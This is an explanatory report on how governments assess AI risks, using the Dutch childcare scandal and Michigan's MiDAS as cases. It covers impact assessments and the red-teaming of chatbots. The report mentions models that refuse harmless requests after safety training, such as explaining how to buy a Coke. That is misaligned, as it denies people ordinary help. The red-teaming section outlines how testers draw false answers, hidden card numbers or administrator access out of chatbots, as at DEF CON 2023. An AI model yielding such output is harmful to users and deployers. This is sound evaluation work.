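# How governments can assess the risks of AI: impact assessments, red-teaming, real-world testing and public participation

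## What the four practices are and what they are meant to catch

Government departments, tax offices, councils and police forces use artificial intelligence to help decide whom to inspect, what to pay and how to answer the public. A mistake can deprive someone of income or damage their reputation, and that person usually cannot turn to a competing office instead. Governments assess the risks of AI to try to find such mistakes before a system goes into use and while it runs. Officials and regulators rely mainly on four practices: impact assessments, red-teaming, real-world testing and public participation. Each is based on a different idea of where knowledge of risk comes from, and people disagree about how much any of them achieves.

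### How public bodies use AI

Many of the systems that public bodies use produce a risk score, a number that stands for how likely a case is to contain an error or a fraud. Staff then look at the highest scores first, which can help them find more errors. *Tax and Customs Administration books good results using risk models* (2019), by the Netherlands Court of Audit, examined two such models at the Dutch tax office and found that the new approach had doubled the share of inspected tax returns found with errors, from 17% to 34%. A fairly simple model for checking VAT refunds caught most of them. About two in three inspected returns still had nothing wrong. Each of those is a false positive, a person or case that a system wrongly flags, and how much it matters depends on what the office does next. A late refund may only be a nuisance to a trader, but a parent whose childcare money stops may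 have to give up work.

Eligibility checks compare an application with a set of rules and with records from employers or other agencies. Police forces use face matching software, which compares a photograph with a stored collection and returns the most likely matches. Newer tools summarise and translate documents, draft letters, or answer the public's questions as chatbots. Agents carry out a task in several steps, such as looking up a record, filling in a form and sending it, with little or no human action in between. The harms to look for depend on the use. For example, a chatbot can give a claimant the wrong deadline, and an agent can change a record it was not meant to change. The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, and US federal rules have a category of "high-impact" AI for systems that are a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights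 or safety.

An AI system usually involves two organisations. The developer, which EU law calls the "provider", builds the system and supplies it to others. The deployer uses it, and in government the deployer is usually the public body. The developer knows what data went into the model, how often it erred in tests and what changed in the last version. The deployer knows the setting, such as how many addresses on file are out of date and what happens to somebody who does not answer a letter. Harm arises from the model and the setting together, so neither organisation can foresee it alone. A council that builds its own system, as Amsterdam did with a welfare model named Smart Check, is both developer and deployer, though its data scientists and caseworkers may still know different things.

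### Two failures

The Dutch state covers part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and settles the account later, so a family can end up owing money. In 2013 the tax office, which runs the scheme, began to use a risk classification model on applications and renewals. Amnesty International, in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), reconstructed how the model worked, largely from an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority. The tax office had built it from past correct and incorrect applications, and a new application scored higher the more it resembled the incorrect ones. Several dozen risk factors each added points, including "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", on which non-citizens scored higher. Low-scoring applications were approved automatically. The highest-scoring ones went to an official for review, and payments stopped in the meantime. The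 official could label the parent a fraudster but received no information about why the case had scored high.

The government told Amnesty that taking account of citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. That is hard to follow, since a score based partly on citizenship is based partly on nationality. The data protection authority later fined the tax office €2.75 million over its handling of dual nationality data, which it called "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper" (*Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*, from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association). Low earners also scored high. The broadcaster RTL Nieuws found that 82.3% of the 1,000 highest scores belonged to households with incomes under €20,000, according to DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud*.

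The office's rules turned wrong flags into ruin. A missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the office to claim back everything it had paid. If a parent with a fraud label owed more than €3,000, the office presumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and so refused repayment in instalments. It also had to show that its fraud detection covered its own costs, which encouraged it to seize money whether or not the accusations were right. Officials also did harm without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Amnesty International therefore treats the algorithm as a small but important part of the scandal.

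Tens of thousands of parents faced false accusations, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. A commission concluded in 2025 that the scandal had played a large part in many cases where the authorities took children from their families. The Dutch current-affairs programme EenVandaag reports in *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing* that recent estimates put the number of those children at nearly 5,000. The tax office had not assessed the model's effects on human rights before using it.

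Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency got a similar result with much cruder software. Its system, MiDAS, started around 2013 and ran on "logic trees", fixed chains of if-then rules. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*, the federal judge David Lawson (2020) called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". When an employer's wage report did not match a claimant's record, MiDAS issued a questionnaire. If the claimant did not reply within 10 days online or 14 on paper, it recorded intentional fraud. It did the same for certain multiple-choice answers, even when the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional. MiDAS then demanded the overpaid money plus a penalty of two to four times that amount, and if the claimant did not pay, the agency took tax refunds and then wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first named plaintiff, drew her last benefits in June 2013.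 She did not answer a questionnaire that appeared in her online account in May 2014, and the agency billed her $34,475, including an alleged overpayment of $7,095.

Much of the trouble began with averaging wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have done both at once. This averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals in one batch of cases that the State of Michigan (2017) reviewed.

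The agency stopped the automatic decisions in August 2015 and reviewed the old ones. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the computer had made alone, as the State of Michigan reported in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It also reversed 44% of another 22,589 that an investigator had handled as well. Human involvement seems to have helped, but less than one would hope. The comparison is rough, because the cases that reached an investigator may have differed from the rest, and staff could work from the same logic trees as the machine. In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received too much money but had not intended fraud.

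Accounts of the case often give a worse figure. For example, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, with an error rate of 93%. That rate matches an earlier, partial review, in which the agency confirmed fraud in 1,462 of 22,427 cases, according to the news site Bridge Michigan.

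The case also shows how knowledge and power are divided between developer and deployer. A software company, Fast Enterprises, wrote the code, but the agency alone set the rules in the logic trees. A consultancy, CSG Government Solutions, had advised that the software should only recommend decisions for an examiner to review, but the agency let the software decide. CSG had also urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud. A judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement for about 3,200 people only in January 2024, as Bridge Michigan reported in *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024). Many others were excluded because the state's supreme court had limited the class to people from whom the agency first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, as the State of Michigan (2022) explained.

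### The four practices

An impact assessment is a documented set of questions that officials answer before and during a system's use, about whom it may harm and what they will do about it. The rationale is that people inside the organisation already have much of the relevant knowledge, or could get it, but overlook it because nobody requires them to write it down. A question about which personal characteristics raise a score would have put the Dutch tax office's citizenship factor on paper in 2013, though officials there might not have objected to it. In 2022 the data protection authority fined the same office over a separate fraud blacklist, and one of the breaches concerned the data protection officer's advice on an assessment of this kind, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'* (2022).

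Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or break its rules. Designers tend to test for the failures they expect, so, the reasoning goes, the dangerous ones come to light only when someone skilled tries to cause them. With a chatbot, testers write requests designed to draw out forbidden answers. The method also suits older software. A tester of MiDAS could have invented an honest claimant who had moved house and left the questionnaire unanswered, and seen the system make a finding of intentional fraud.

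In real-world testing, also called field testing, the deployer observes a system with real users or real cases under limits, before or during full use. A test limited by time, place or number of cases is a pilot. Supporters of field testing hold that real settings produce failures nobody can foresee at a desk, caused by things like stale records, hurried staff and people who misread a form. Michigan could have run MiDAS on a few hundred claims while examiners decided the same claims separately and no money changed hands. If the error rate had been anywhere near the one the agency later found, a much smaller sample would have been enough to reveal the problem.

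Public participation gives affected people or the wider public a part in deciding whether and how a public body uses a system. One argument for it is that people who live with a system notice things that its developer and deployer cannot see. Former claimants in Michigan could have explained that people stop reading an agency's messages once their benefits end, as Cahoo did, or that they move, like her fellow plaintiff Kristen Mendyk, whose questionnaire went to her old address. A separate argument, based on legitimacy, is that those who bear a risk should have a say in whether to take it, even if they have no special knowledge.

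How well each of the four practices is done depends a lot on who does it. An independent review is a check by people who did not build, buy or sponsor the system.

### Two objections and three tests

Some critics think the practices lend respectability to systems a government ought to refuse. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) quotes Hans de Zwart, a Dutch digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, as saying that the city had used "all the tools in the responsible-AI tool kit" on what was "fundamentally a bad idea". If scoring welfare applicants for suspicion is wrong in itself, a clean bias test makes matters worse, because it gives the system approval. One can accept much of this criticism and still want the practices. Amnesty International asks the Dutch government to make human rights assessments mandatory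 and binding, and to keep "black box" systems, whose workings their users cannot see, out of fraud detection altogether. The objection is strongest where an assessment cannot end in a refusal.

Other critics complain that the practices delay useful systems while the human process escapes scrutiny. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked in the same article why people hold AI "to a higher standard than human agents". The case of the 6,047 Ghanaian applicants supports his point, because officials singled them out with an ordinary database query. So does the Dutch VAT model, which would have helped nobody while it waited for approval. Michigan's MiDAS system is a counterexample, although it was supposed to "increase timeliness and quality" in fraud decisions, according to a second 2020 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics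 Inc. et al*. The state refunded more than $20.8 million before it paid the settlement, and a few months' delay would have cost it far less.

These practices can be judged by whether they find real problems, change decisions and reduce harm. A practice can pass one of these tests and fail the next. In 2016 and 2017 four Dutch advisory bodies warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. They were right, but those responsible took years to acknowledge the damage. CSG's advice about examiners in Michigan also went unheeded. Even when decisions change, harm to the public may not fall much. The Dutch tax office gave up its risk model, yet the data protection authority wrote in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" and that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms, as DutchNews reported in *Government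 still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

Most of the evidence on the four practices concerns whether they find problems and change decisions. Researchers can count the flaws that testers report and see whether an agency later altered or dropped a system. Evidence on harm is much scarcer, because harm appears late and falls on people outside the organisation, and showing that a practice prevented it requires estimating what would have happened otherwise. Even harm that did happen is difficult to count. The Dutch state has compensated 44,000 people for the childcare benefits scandal, but *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, 2026) reports a claim by sources of the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of them were never victims. The state had assumed that these parents received no letter warning them that their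 payments would stop, but many apparently had. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the claim, and said it could not give a number without reassessing every file.

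## Impact assessments: finding harms by answering questions before use

Harm to the public often comes to light years after the decisions that caused it. Supporters of impact assessments therefore argue that officials should ask about harm before a system is used, when changing the design takes little more than editing a document. Once staff depend on the software, the same change may require rewriting code, retraining people and reopening thousands of old cases, as it did in Michigan.

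Supporters also value the written record. If an official has stated on paper that a system will not disadvantage foreign nationals, then courts, journalists and claimants can hold the official to it. It helps if the rules name the person who must answer. In Canada that is the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, a senior civil servant, or somebody whom the department's head has named instead, under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. (The Treasury Board is the committee of ministers that sets rules for federal departments, and the Secretariat is its staff.)

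A third argument is that impact assessments could increase public trust. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2018), by Noel Corriveau, a government lawyer working at the Secretariat, cites a poll in which only 28% of Canadians accepted the use of AI to carry out policies such as those on who may immigrate, and only 30% accepted algorithms that decide who gets government support. Corriveau argued that advanced technology is of little use if people do not trust it, and proposed an impact assessment as part of the solution. The poll is evidence of distrust, but not that a questionnaire would reduce it.

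The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, compares assessments with earlier ethics codes, which were vague enough for companies to interpret to suit their business interests and gave developers little practical guidance. A required check before use can at least stop a harmful system from reaching the public, while general principles mostly help people judge it afterwards.

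### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's directive took effect in 2019 and applies to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. It covers both machine learning and software that follows fixed rules, if the system replaces or assists an official's judgment. This includes software that only gives an officer a score or a summary to consider. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive also covers a pilot if its results affect real people. It does not cover a program that merely applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18.

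By that test, Michigan's MiDAS would probably have needed an assessment, because it inferred intent from an unanswered questionnaire, and inferring intent takes judgment. A Canadian version of the Dutch childcare model might not have needed one. The Dutch tax office ran that model, and the directive does not cover Canada's equivalent, the Canada Revenue Agency, because of the law that governs the agency. The directive also excludes national security systems, although the government advises departments to meet as many of the requirements as they safely can.

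A department in scope completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment at the start of the design phase, preferably with a team that has legal, technical and service expertise. It completes the questionnaire again before the system goes into production, in case the finished system differs from the planned one, and publishes the second set of results on a government website. It must then review the answers on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

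As of May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning what the department has done to reduce the risk. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 and 34. The risk questions fall into six areas:

- the project, including the reasons for automating and whether it serves disadvantaged groups;
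- the system, including who developed it and what it can do;
- the algorithm, including whether staff can explain its outputs and how it uses protected characteristics;
- the decision that it makes or supports;
- the impact on rights, dignity, health, income and the environment, and how long a wrong decision would last;
- the data, including whether it is personal and where it comes from.

The mitigation questions cover whom the department consulted, and then matters such as data quality, privacy, audit trails and the route for appeals.

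Each answer carries a number of points, with more points for the questions that the Secretariat thinks matter more. The points for risk add up to a "raw impact score" of at most 169. The points for mitigation add up to at most 77. If the department earns less than 80% of the available mitigation points, its final score is simply the raw impact score. If it earns 80% or more, it deducts 15% from the raw score. The final score, as a percentage, places the project in one of four impact levels, and the level determines which safeguards the department must put in place. The main ones in the 2023 text of the directive were these:

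| Level | Score | Outside expert review | Who makes the final decision | Approval to operate | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | None | General explanation on a website |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | None | Individual explanation with each refusal |
| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human | The department's top official | Individual explanation with each refusal |
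| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human | Treasury Board | Individual explanation with each refusal |

The government amended the directive again in June 2025. The Government of Canada's draft *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept the requirement for a human decision at Levels III and IV, and added approval by the responsible assistant deputy minister at Levels I and II. It also proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overruled the system, and use those records to correct problems. Departments could then compare the answers they gave before use with what happened later, which a questionnaire alone would not allow.

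### A worked example

Suppose a federal department wants software to sort claims for a disability benefit. The model learns from past decisions and marks each claim "likely eligible" or "needs closer review". Officials fill in the questionnaire and get the scores in the last column, which are invented for this example.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Invented points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
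| System | 9 | 17 | 10 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **95** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 | 56 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | **60** |

The raw score of 95 is 56% of the maximum, which puts the system at Level III. The department has earned 60 of the 77 mitigation points, or 78%, so it gets no deduction. A human must make the final decision on every claim, and the department's top official must approve the system.

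Before publishing, the team adds an audit trail and documents the appeals process more fully, which earns two more points. The mitigation score is now 62, or 80.5%. The department deducts 15% of 95, which is 14.25, and the final score falls to 80.75. That is 48% of the maximum, so the project is now Level II. Under the 2023 text, the software may decide claims alone and needs no special approval.

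This is defensible, because a department that keeps good records and has a working appeals process runs a lower risk, and a reward for reaching 80% gives officials a reason to do more than the minimum. But the reward is all or nothing, so a department with 61 points gets no deduction and one with 62 gets all of it. The department also gains an audit trail, which helps to reconstruct a wrong refusal, but loses a human decision that might have prevented it.

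The deduction moves a project down a level only if its raw score is near the bottom of a bracket. A project with a raw score between about 59% and 75% stays at Level III however good its mitigation is, and one above about 88% stays at Level IV. Adopting the safeguards that a level requires does not lower the level. A department can change a project's level only by completing a new assessment with updated information.

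Consultations are worth 10 of the 77 mitigation points, and the remaining 67 are enough to pass the 80% mark, so a department that did nearly everything else could earn the deduction without consulting anyone. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also instructs officials who do not know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for something it cannot confirm, but it means that unknown risks are scored as low risks. If the supplier of the disability model refused to describe its training data and the team had to mark 12 points' worth of risk questions as unknown, the raw score would drop to 83, or 49%. Because the officials knew less about the project, it would be at Level II even without mitigation credit.

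### What Canada's reviewers found

In 2022, three members of the Secretariat's staff, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, examined how the directive was working. Their report, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, gave the staff's position, which the government had not adopted at the time. Departments had published only five assessments by then, which the reviewers attributed partly to the pandemic and partly to the rule that exempted older systems.

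Their most basic criticism was that departments had to describe a system's risks but did not have to say why they wanted to automate the decision or what limits they would set on the system's use. An official could answer every question carefully and never consider whether the project was a good idea. Other gaps were more technical. Departments had to test their data for bias but not the model that used the data. They had to give people a "meaningful explanation" of a decision, but nobody had defined the term. Because the directive set no date for publishing an assessment, a department could release it long after the system had started to affect people, when the design would be more expensive to change.

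The reviewers also doubted one of the main safeguards, the requirement that a human make the final decision at Levels III and IV. People tend to treat a computer's output as objective, a habit known as automation bias. Michigan's experience gives some support to this doubt, since the state later reversed many fraud findings that an investigator had also handled. If the human mostly accepts the computer's output, Levels II and III differ less than they seem to.

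The government acted on much of this. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the April 2023 amendments widened the directive's scope and added measures on explanation, bias testing and expert review. The directive now covers decisions about federal employees, such as automated screening of job applicants, which the original had left out. The government also added questions to the questionnaire about the reasons for automation and about effects on people with disabilities. Consultation was harder to fix. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* reports that people who commented on the review found departments inconsistent in whom they consulted while completing assessments.

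A department must now write down its reasons for automating, but no set of answers automatically leads to a refusal. Even a Level IV system can go ahead if the Treasury Board approves it. The Board could refuse, and a very high score may make ministers more inclined to do so. But the questionnaire mostly determines how a department should automate, so it does little to address critics' objection that some systems should not exist.

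There is less evidence on how good the completed assessments are. For *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024), a World Privacy Forum report, Kate Kaye interviewed two of the officials who run the scheme, when departments had published 22 assessments. One of them, Benoit Deshaies, said that quality had improved over five years but remained uneven. In the early years IT departments often completed the assessments, and he thought that technical staff without a background in law or human rights might not be equipped to do so. Because he was judging his own scheme, his admission of unevenness is more persuasive than his claim of improvement. Kaye worried that scores can hide errors and that people can read too much into them, especially when there is little guidance on how to use them.

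### Europe's two assessments

The EU's older instrument is the data protection impact assessment, which does not use a points system. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, has required it since 2018 wherever the use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The organisation describes what it will do with the data and why, judges whether this is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to the people concerned and sets out measures to reduce them. It must seek the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one. If it cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator before it starts. The regulator can then object, which gives this assessment more force than most. Regulators sometimes punish organisations for getting the procedure wrong, as with the Dutch tax office's fine over its fraud blacklist, although that fine came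 after the damage was done.

The assessment is limited because it starts from personal data. An AI system can treat people unfairly, or leave them unable to challenge a decision, even if the organisation collects and stores all its data properly. The European Parliament pressed for a wider assessment when it negotiated the AI Act, and Mantelero describes the result as a compromise. The Commission's proposal had stressed fundamental rights but, in his view, had not built them adequately into its rules, which resemble those for product safety. The new duty drew on data protection practice and on human rights impact assessments, which companies had already carried out for projects such as mines.

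Article 27 of the Act places that duty on deployers (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 27*). Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must carry out a "fundamental rights impact assessment" before they first use a high-risk AI system from Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. The list includes systems that evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits, but the duty does not extend to the list's entry on critical infrastructure. The duty also applies to businesses that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance, as the section headings of the *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) set out.

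The assessment has six required parts, (a) to (f). If the Dutch tax office had faced this duty over its childcare model, it would have had to write down:

- (a) how it would use the system: to score applications, and to stop payments on those with the highest scores;
- (b) for how long and how often: on every application, with no end date;
- (c) who was likely to be affected: parents, and in particular those on low incomes and those without Dutch citizenship;
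- (d) the specific risks of harm to those groups, taking into account what the developer had disclosed about the system;
- (e) the human oversight: an official who did not know why the score was high;
- (f) what it would do if the harm occurred, including who was responsible internally and how parents could complain.

The tax office's written answers to parts (c) and (e) would have looked bad, and that is the strongest argument for doing the assessment. But Article 27 would not have required the tax office to draw any conclusion from them. It includes no test of whether a system's benefits justify the harm, and no result rules a system out. The deployer must report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, but need not wait for its permission to use the system. In exceptional situations, such as when public security is at stake, the deployer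 may be exempt from reporting.

The Act would probably not have covered MiDAS at all. The preamble excludes software that only carries out rules defined by people, and MiDAS ran on such rules. The Canadian directive is wider on this point, since it applies whether or not a system counts as AI.

Article 27 lets organisations avoid duplicate work. If a data protection assessment already meets one of the requirements, the new assessment supplements it. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on its own earlier assessments or on one that the developer carried out. However, a deployer that copies the developer's assessment may leave out what only the deployer knows about its own setting.

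The duty was due to apply in August 2026, and older guides still give that date. The EU changed the timetable with the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the obligations for Annex III uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, while the Act's core requirements stay the same. The date for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, which Article 27 does not cover, is 2 August 2028.

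Article 27 also requires the EU's AI Office to produce a template questionnaire, with an automated tool, which deployers must complete and submit when they notify the authority. The notification step therefore depends on the AI Office producing the template. Its content will matter a great deal because the six parts of the assessment are only headings. Mantelero calls the design of a method for identifying and assessing risks to fundamental rights the "elephant in the room" of the Act, and notes how little experience anyone has of doing this for AI. A template that made deployers estimate how many people a wrong flag would affect, and how badly, might produce a more useful assessment than one with a box for each heading, which would produce six short paragraphs.

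### Discussion in place of a score

Dutch public bodies have an alternative based on discussion, a human rights and algorithms assessment called the Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes (IAMA). Janneke Gerards, Mirko Tobias Schäfer and colleagues at Utrecht University developed it for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021. A team, typically including a project leader, a data scientist, a lawyer and someone who knows the service, meets to discuss a list of open questions. The team records its answers and reasons without assigning points or levels.

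The questions come in four parts. The team first discusses why the public body wants an algorithm and what it hopes to achieve, then the data and the algorithm itself, and then how staff will use the output. The last part is about fundamental rights and follows the reasoning a court would use. The team identifies which rights the algorithm affects and what specific laws apply, and judges how serious the interference is. It then considers whether the algorithm serves a legitimate aim, whether it is likely to achieve that aim, whether a less intrusive method would do, and whether the benefit is worth the interference.

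For the invented disability tool, the Canadian questionnaire would produce a score that determines whether a human must make the final decision. An IAMA team would have to discuss whether it is fair to check some disabled claimants more closely because they resemble people the department refused in the past, a discussion that neither the Canadian questionnaire nor Article 27 requires. The team could decide that it is unfair and recommend that the department hire more caseworkers instead.

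The Dutch method lacks the advantages of a score. A minister cannot compare two discussions as easily as two percentages, and an answer that points to serious harm does not automatically trigger a safeguard. The method also depends heavily on who takes part. If the project leader has chosen the team and it has a launch date to meet, a lawyer with doubts may be outnumbered. A department could use both methods, using the discussion to decide whether to go ahead and the score to set the safeguards.

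### Who decides what counts as an impact

Under all of these methods, the organisation that wants the system also describes its effects, which some scholars see as a fundamental flaw. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between harms, which people experience, and impacts, which are what an assessment measures in their place. Suppose the disability benefit team measures the impact of a wrong flag as the average delay in days, because that is easy to measure, and reports a delay of three weeks. That figure can be accurate and still leave out the harm to a claimant who loses a flat in those three weeks. The paper argues that whoever chooses the measure largely settles what the organisation will have to answer for, so the people who may suffer the harm should take part in the choice.

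The Dutch government's denial that nationality was a risk factor is a clear example of how an impact assessment can miss a harm when the person answering is mistaken. An official who believed the denial would have answered "no" when asked whether the model used nationality, and the assessment would have recorded no impact.

Andrew Selbst, a law professor, argues in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) that regulators have to rely on the cooperation of the people who build a system, because only they know enough about it to assess it. But the goals of the organisations they work for will shape how they read the questions. Selbst is writing mostly about companies, which want to make money and avoid lawsuits, but public bodies have pressures too. Fraud detection at the Dutch tax office had to pay for itself, so an assessor there would have had a strong reason to count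 money recovered as a benefit, and little reason to ask whether the office was entitled to it.

Fixed questions reduce the assessor's freedom. In Canada, the Secretariat writes the questions and sets the points, which makes it harder for departments to leave out impacts they would rather not mention, though officials still choose the answers. Projects at Levels II to IV must also undergo expert review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Reviewers using the government's *Complete the review checklist* consider whether mistakes in the answers would change the impact level. However, a department that wrongly scores its project at Level I avoids the review that might have found the error.

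Selbst's own reply is that even if assessments do not make organisations behave better, they create documents that teach outsiders how these systems work, and lawmakers can use that knowledge to write better rules. This seems right. In Canada, the published assessments are the main public source of information for immigration lawyers such as William Tao about the software that sorts their clients' applications. Tao has criticised the process, but he told Kaye he was surprised when the immigration department released a detailed analysis of a tool for sorting work permit applications from young people. The analysis helped lawyers discover that an applicant's country of origin, travel history and medical requests affected how the tool categorised them.

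The Dutch parents never received this kind of fact about their own scores. But the lawyers found it in an additional document, an analysis by gender and other characteristics, and not in the scored questionnaire. Lawyers had asked for such documents before with little success, so how much outsiders learn from an assessment still depends a good deal on what the department chooses to release.

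## Red-teaming: finding failures by attacking the system

A questionnaire covers only the failures that somebody thought to ask about. A department could answer all 65 of Canada's risk questions honestly and still launch a chatbot that gives the wrong deadline to any claimant who mentions a hospital stay, because nobody there had tested that case. Supporters of red-teaming want people to look for such failures on purpose. They also argue that an official who fills in a form usually wants the project to go ahead, while a tester succeeds by finding something wrong.

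According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s for groups that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, and computer security specialists later adopted it for people who think like an attacker. Red-teaming suits language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, particularly well because they accept any sentence in any language, so nobody can test every input. Michigan's MiDAS, by contrast, accepted a limited set of answers and followed fixed rules, so an examiner could in principle have tried every path through it.

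Feffer and colleagues are critics of how companies and regulators talk about red-teaming, which makes one of their findings more persuasive. In all six exercises they studied, testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. (All six had public reports, and an exercise that finds nothing may be less likely to get one.)

Some supporters add that the attackers should come from outside the developer. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, argue that in-house teams tend to sort harms into the developer's own categories and often lack diversity. Most people who can run large tests work for the AI laboratories. A small firm that builds a product on a laboratory's model may therefore trust that the model is safe, and a council that buys the product may trust the firm.

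### An exercise step by step

Suppose a department that pays a disability benefit wants a chatbot to answer claimants' questions. Before anyone attacks it, the department has to write down the rules the chatbot must follow. For example, it must not give a wrong deadline, reveal anything about another claimant, advise anybody to withhold information, or promise a decision that only an officer can make. Without such rules, testers may find odd answers, but nobody can say which ones matter. Feffer and colleagues suggest asking at this stage which version of the system the testers will attack, what safeguards it already has, which weaknesses the exercise is looking for and why those come first, and how much risk the organisation will accept.

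The department then chooses its testers. Experts can dig into one subject for a long time, while members of the public bring more varied experience but usually have less time. In the six exercises, crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two developers reported six or seven months of testing before release. Some testers with little time kept returning to the kinds of failure that were easiest to produce and left harder ones alone. Automated tools, often other language models, can generate thousands of test questions, but they mostly find the kinds of failure covered by their own training data. Many teams combine these approaches. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2024), based on tests of more than 100 products at Microsoft, says that automation can cover more of the risks but that people remain crucial.

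For the disability chatbot, a sensible team might include a benefits adviser, a security specialist and some former claimants. Some would play people with bad intentions, while others would play people who are confused or writing in their second language.

During the sessions the testers talk to the chatbot and save every exchange. The organisers have to decide how much direction to give them. Vague instructions avoid steering everybody toward the problems the department already suspects, but they can produce many findings that have little to do with benefits. Testers should also make the same attempt more than once, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) lists this among its lessons from testing. An attack that works 2% of the time will probably fail on a single try, but somebody who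 tries it 50 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

Next, somebody has to judge the reported flaws. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes a public event at the 2024 DEF CON hacker convention, where the organisers asked whether each flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model's documentation. The adjudicators, from the Allen Institute for AI and UL Research Institutes, found it essential to separate systematic flaws from single bad answers. The department may accept a disability chatbot that gives one wrong deadline in a thousand tries, but a chatbot that gives a wrong deadline whenever a claimant mentions a hospital has a defect that will affect the same kind of person every time.

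Feffer and colleagues separate risks that everyone agrees on, such as leaking private information, from risks that reasonable people disagree about, such as hateful speech. Of the 104 research papers they surveyed, 69 dealt only with the second kind and 19 only with the first. Much published red-teaming therefore depends on the values of whoever judges the answers.

Finally, after the department or its supplier repairs the system, the testers should repeat the original attacks and try some variations, since a repair may block one wording and leave the weakness in place. They should also ask the chatbot ordinary questions, because a model trained to be careful can start refusing harmless requests. One study that Feffer and colleagues cite found that some models refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke. A disability chatbot that refused to discuss medication would follow most of its rules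 but be of little use.

### Public exercises in 2023 and 2024

The best-known public exercise took place at DEF CON in Las Vegas in August 2023, with the White House's support. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) explains that officials wanted to show that outside testing, long familiar in computer security, could also uncover bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy in AI systems. Leading AI companies supplied their models, and the organisers promised them the data so that they could improve those models.

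Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested eight models on 21 topics. They exchanged 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations, according to the organisers' figures in Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*, and 220 of them were community college students. Contestants submitted 2,702 attempts for judging. ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses. Here's what they found* gives the share that the judges accepted:

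| What contestants tried to get from the chatbot | Successful submissions |
|---|---|
| Faulty mathematics | 76% |
| False geography | 61% |
| Hidden card numbers or administrator access | more than half |
| False legal information | 45% |
| Overcorrection, such as praising a minority group but refusing to praise the majority | 40% |
| A claim that one group of people is worth less than another | 24% |
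| Excuses for human rights violations, such as forced child labour | 20% |

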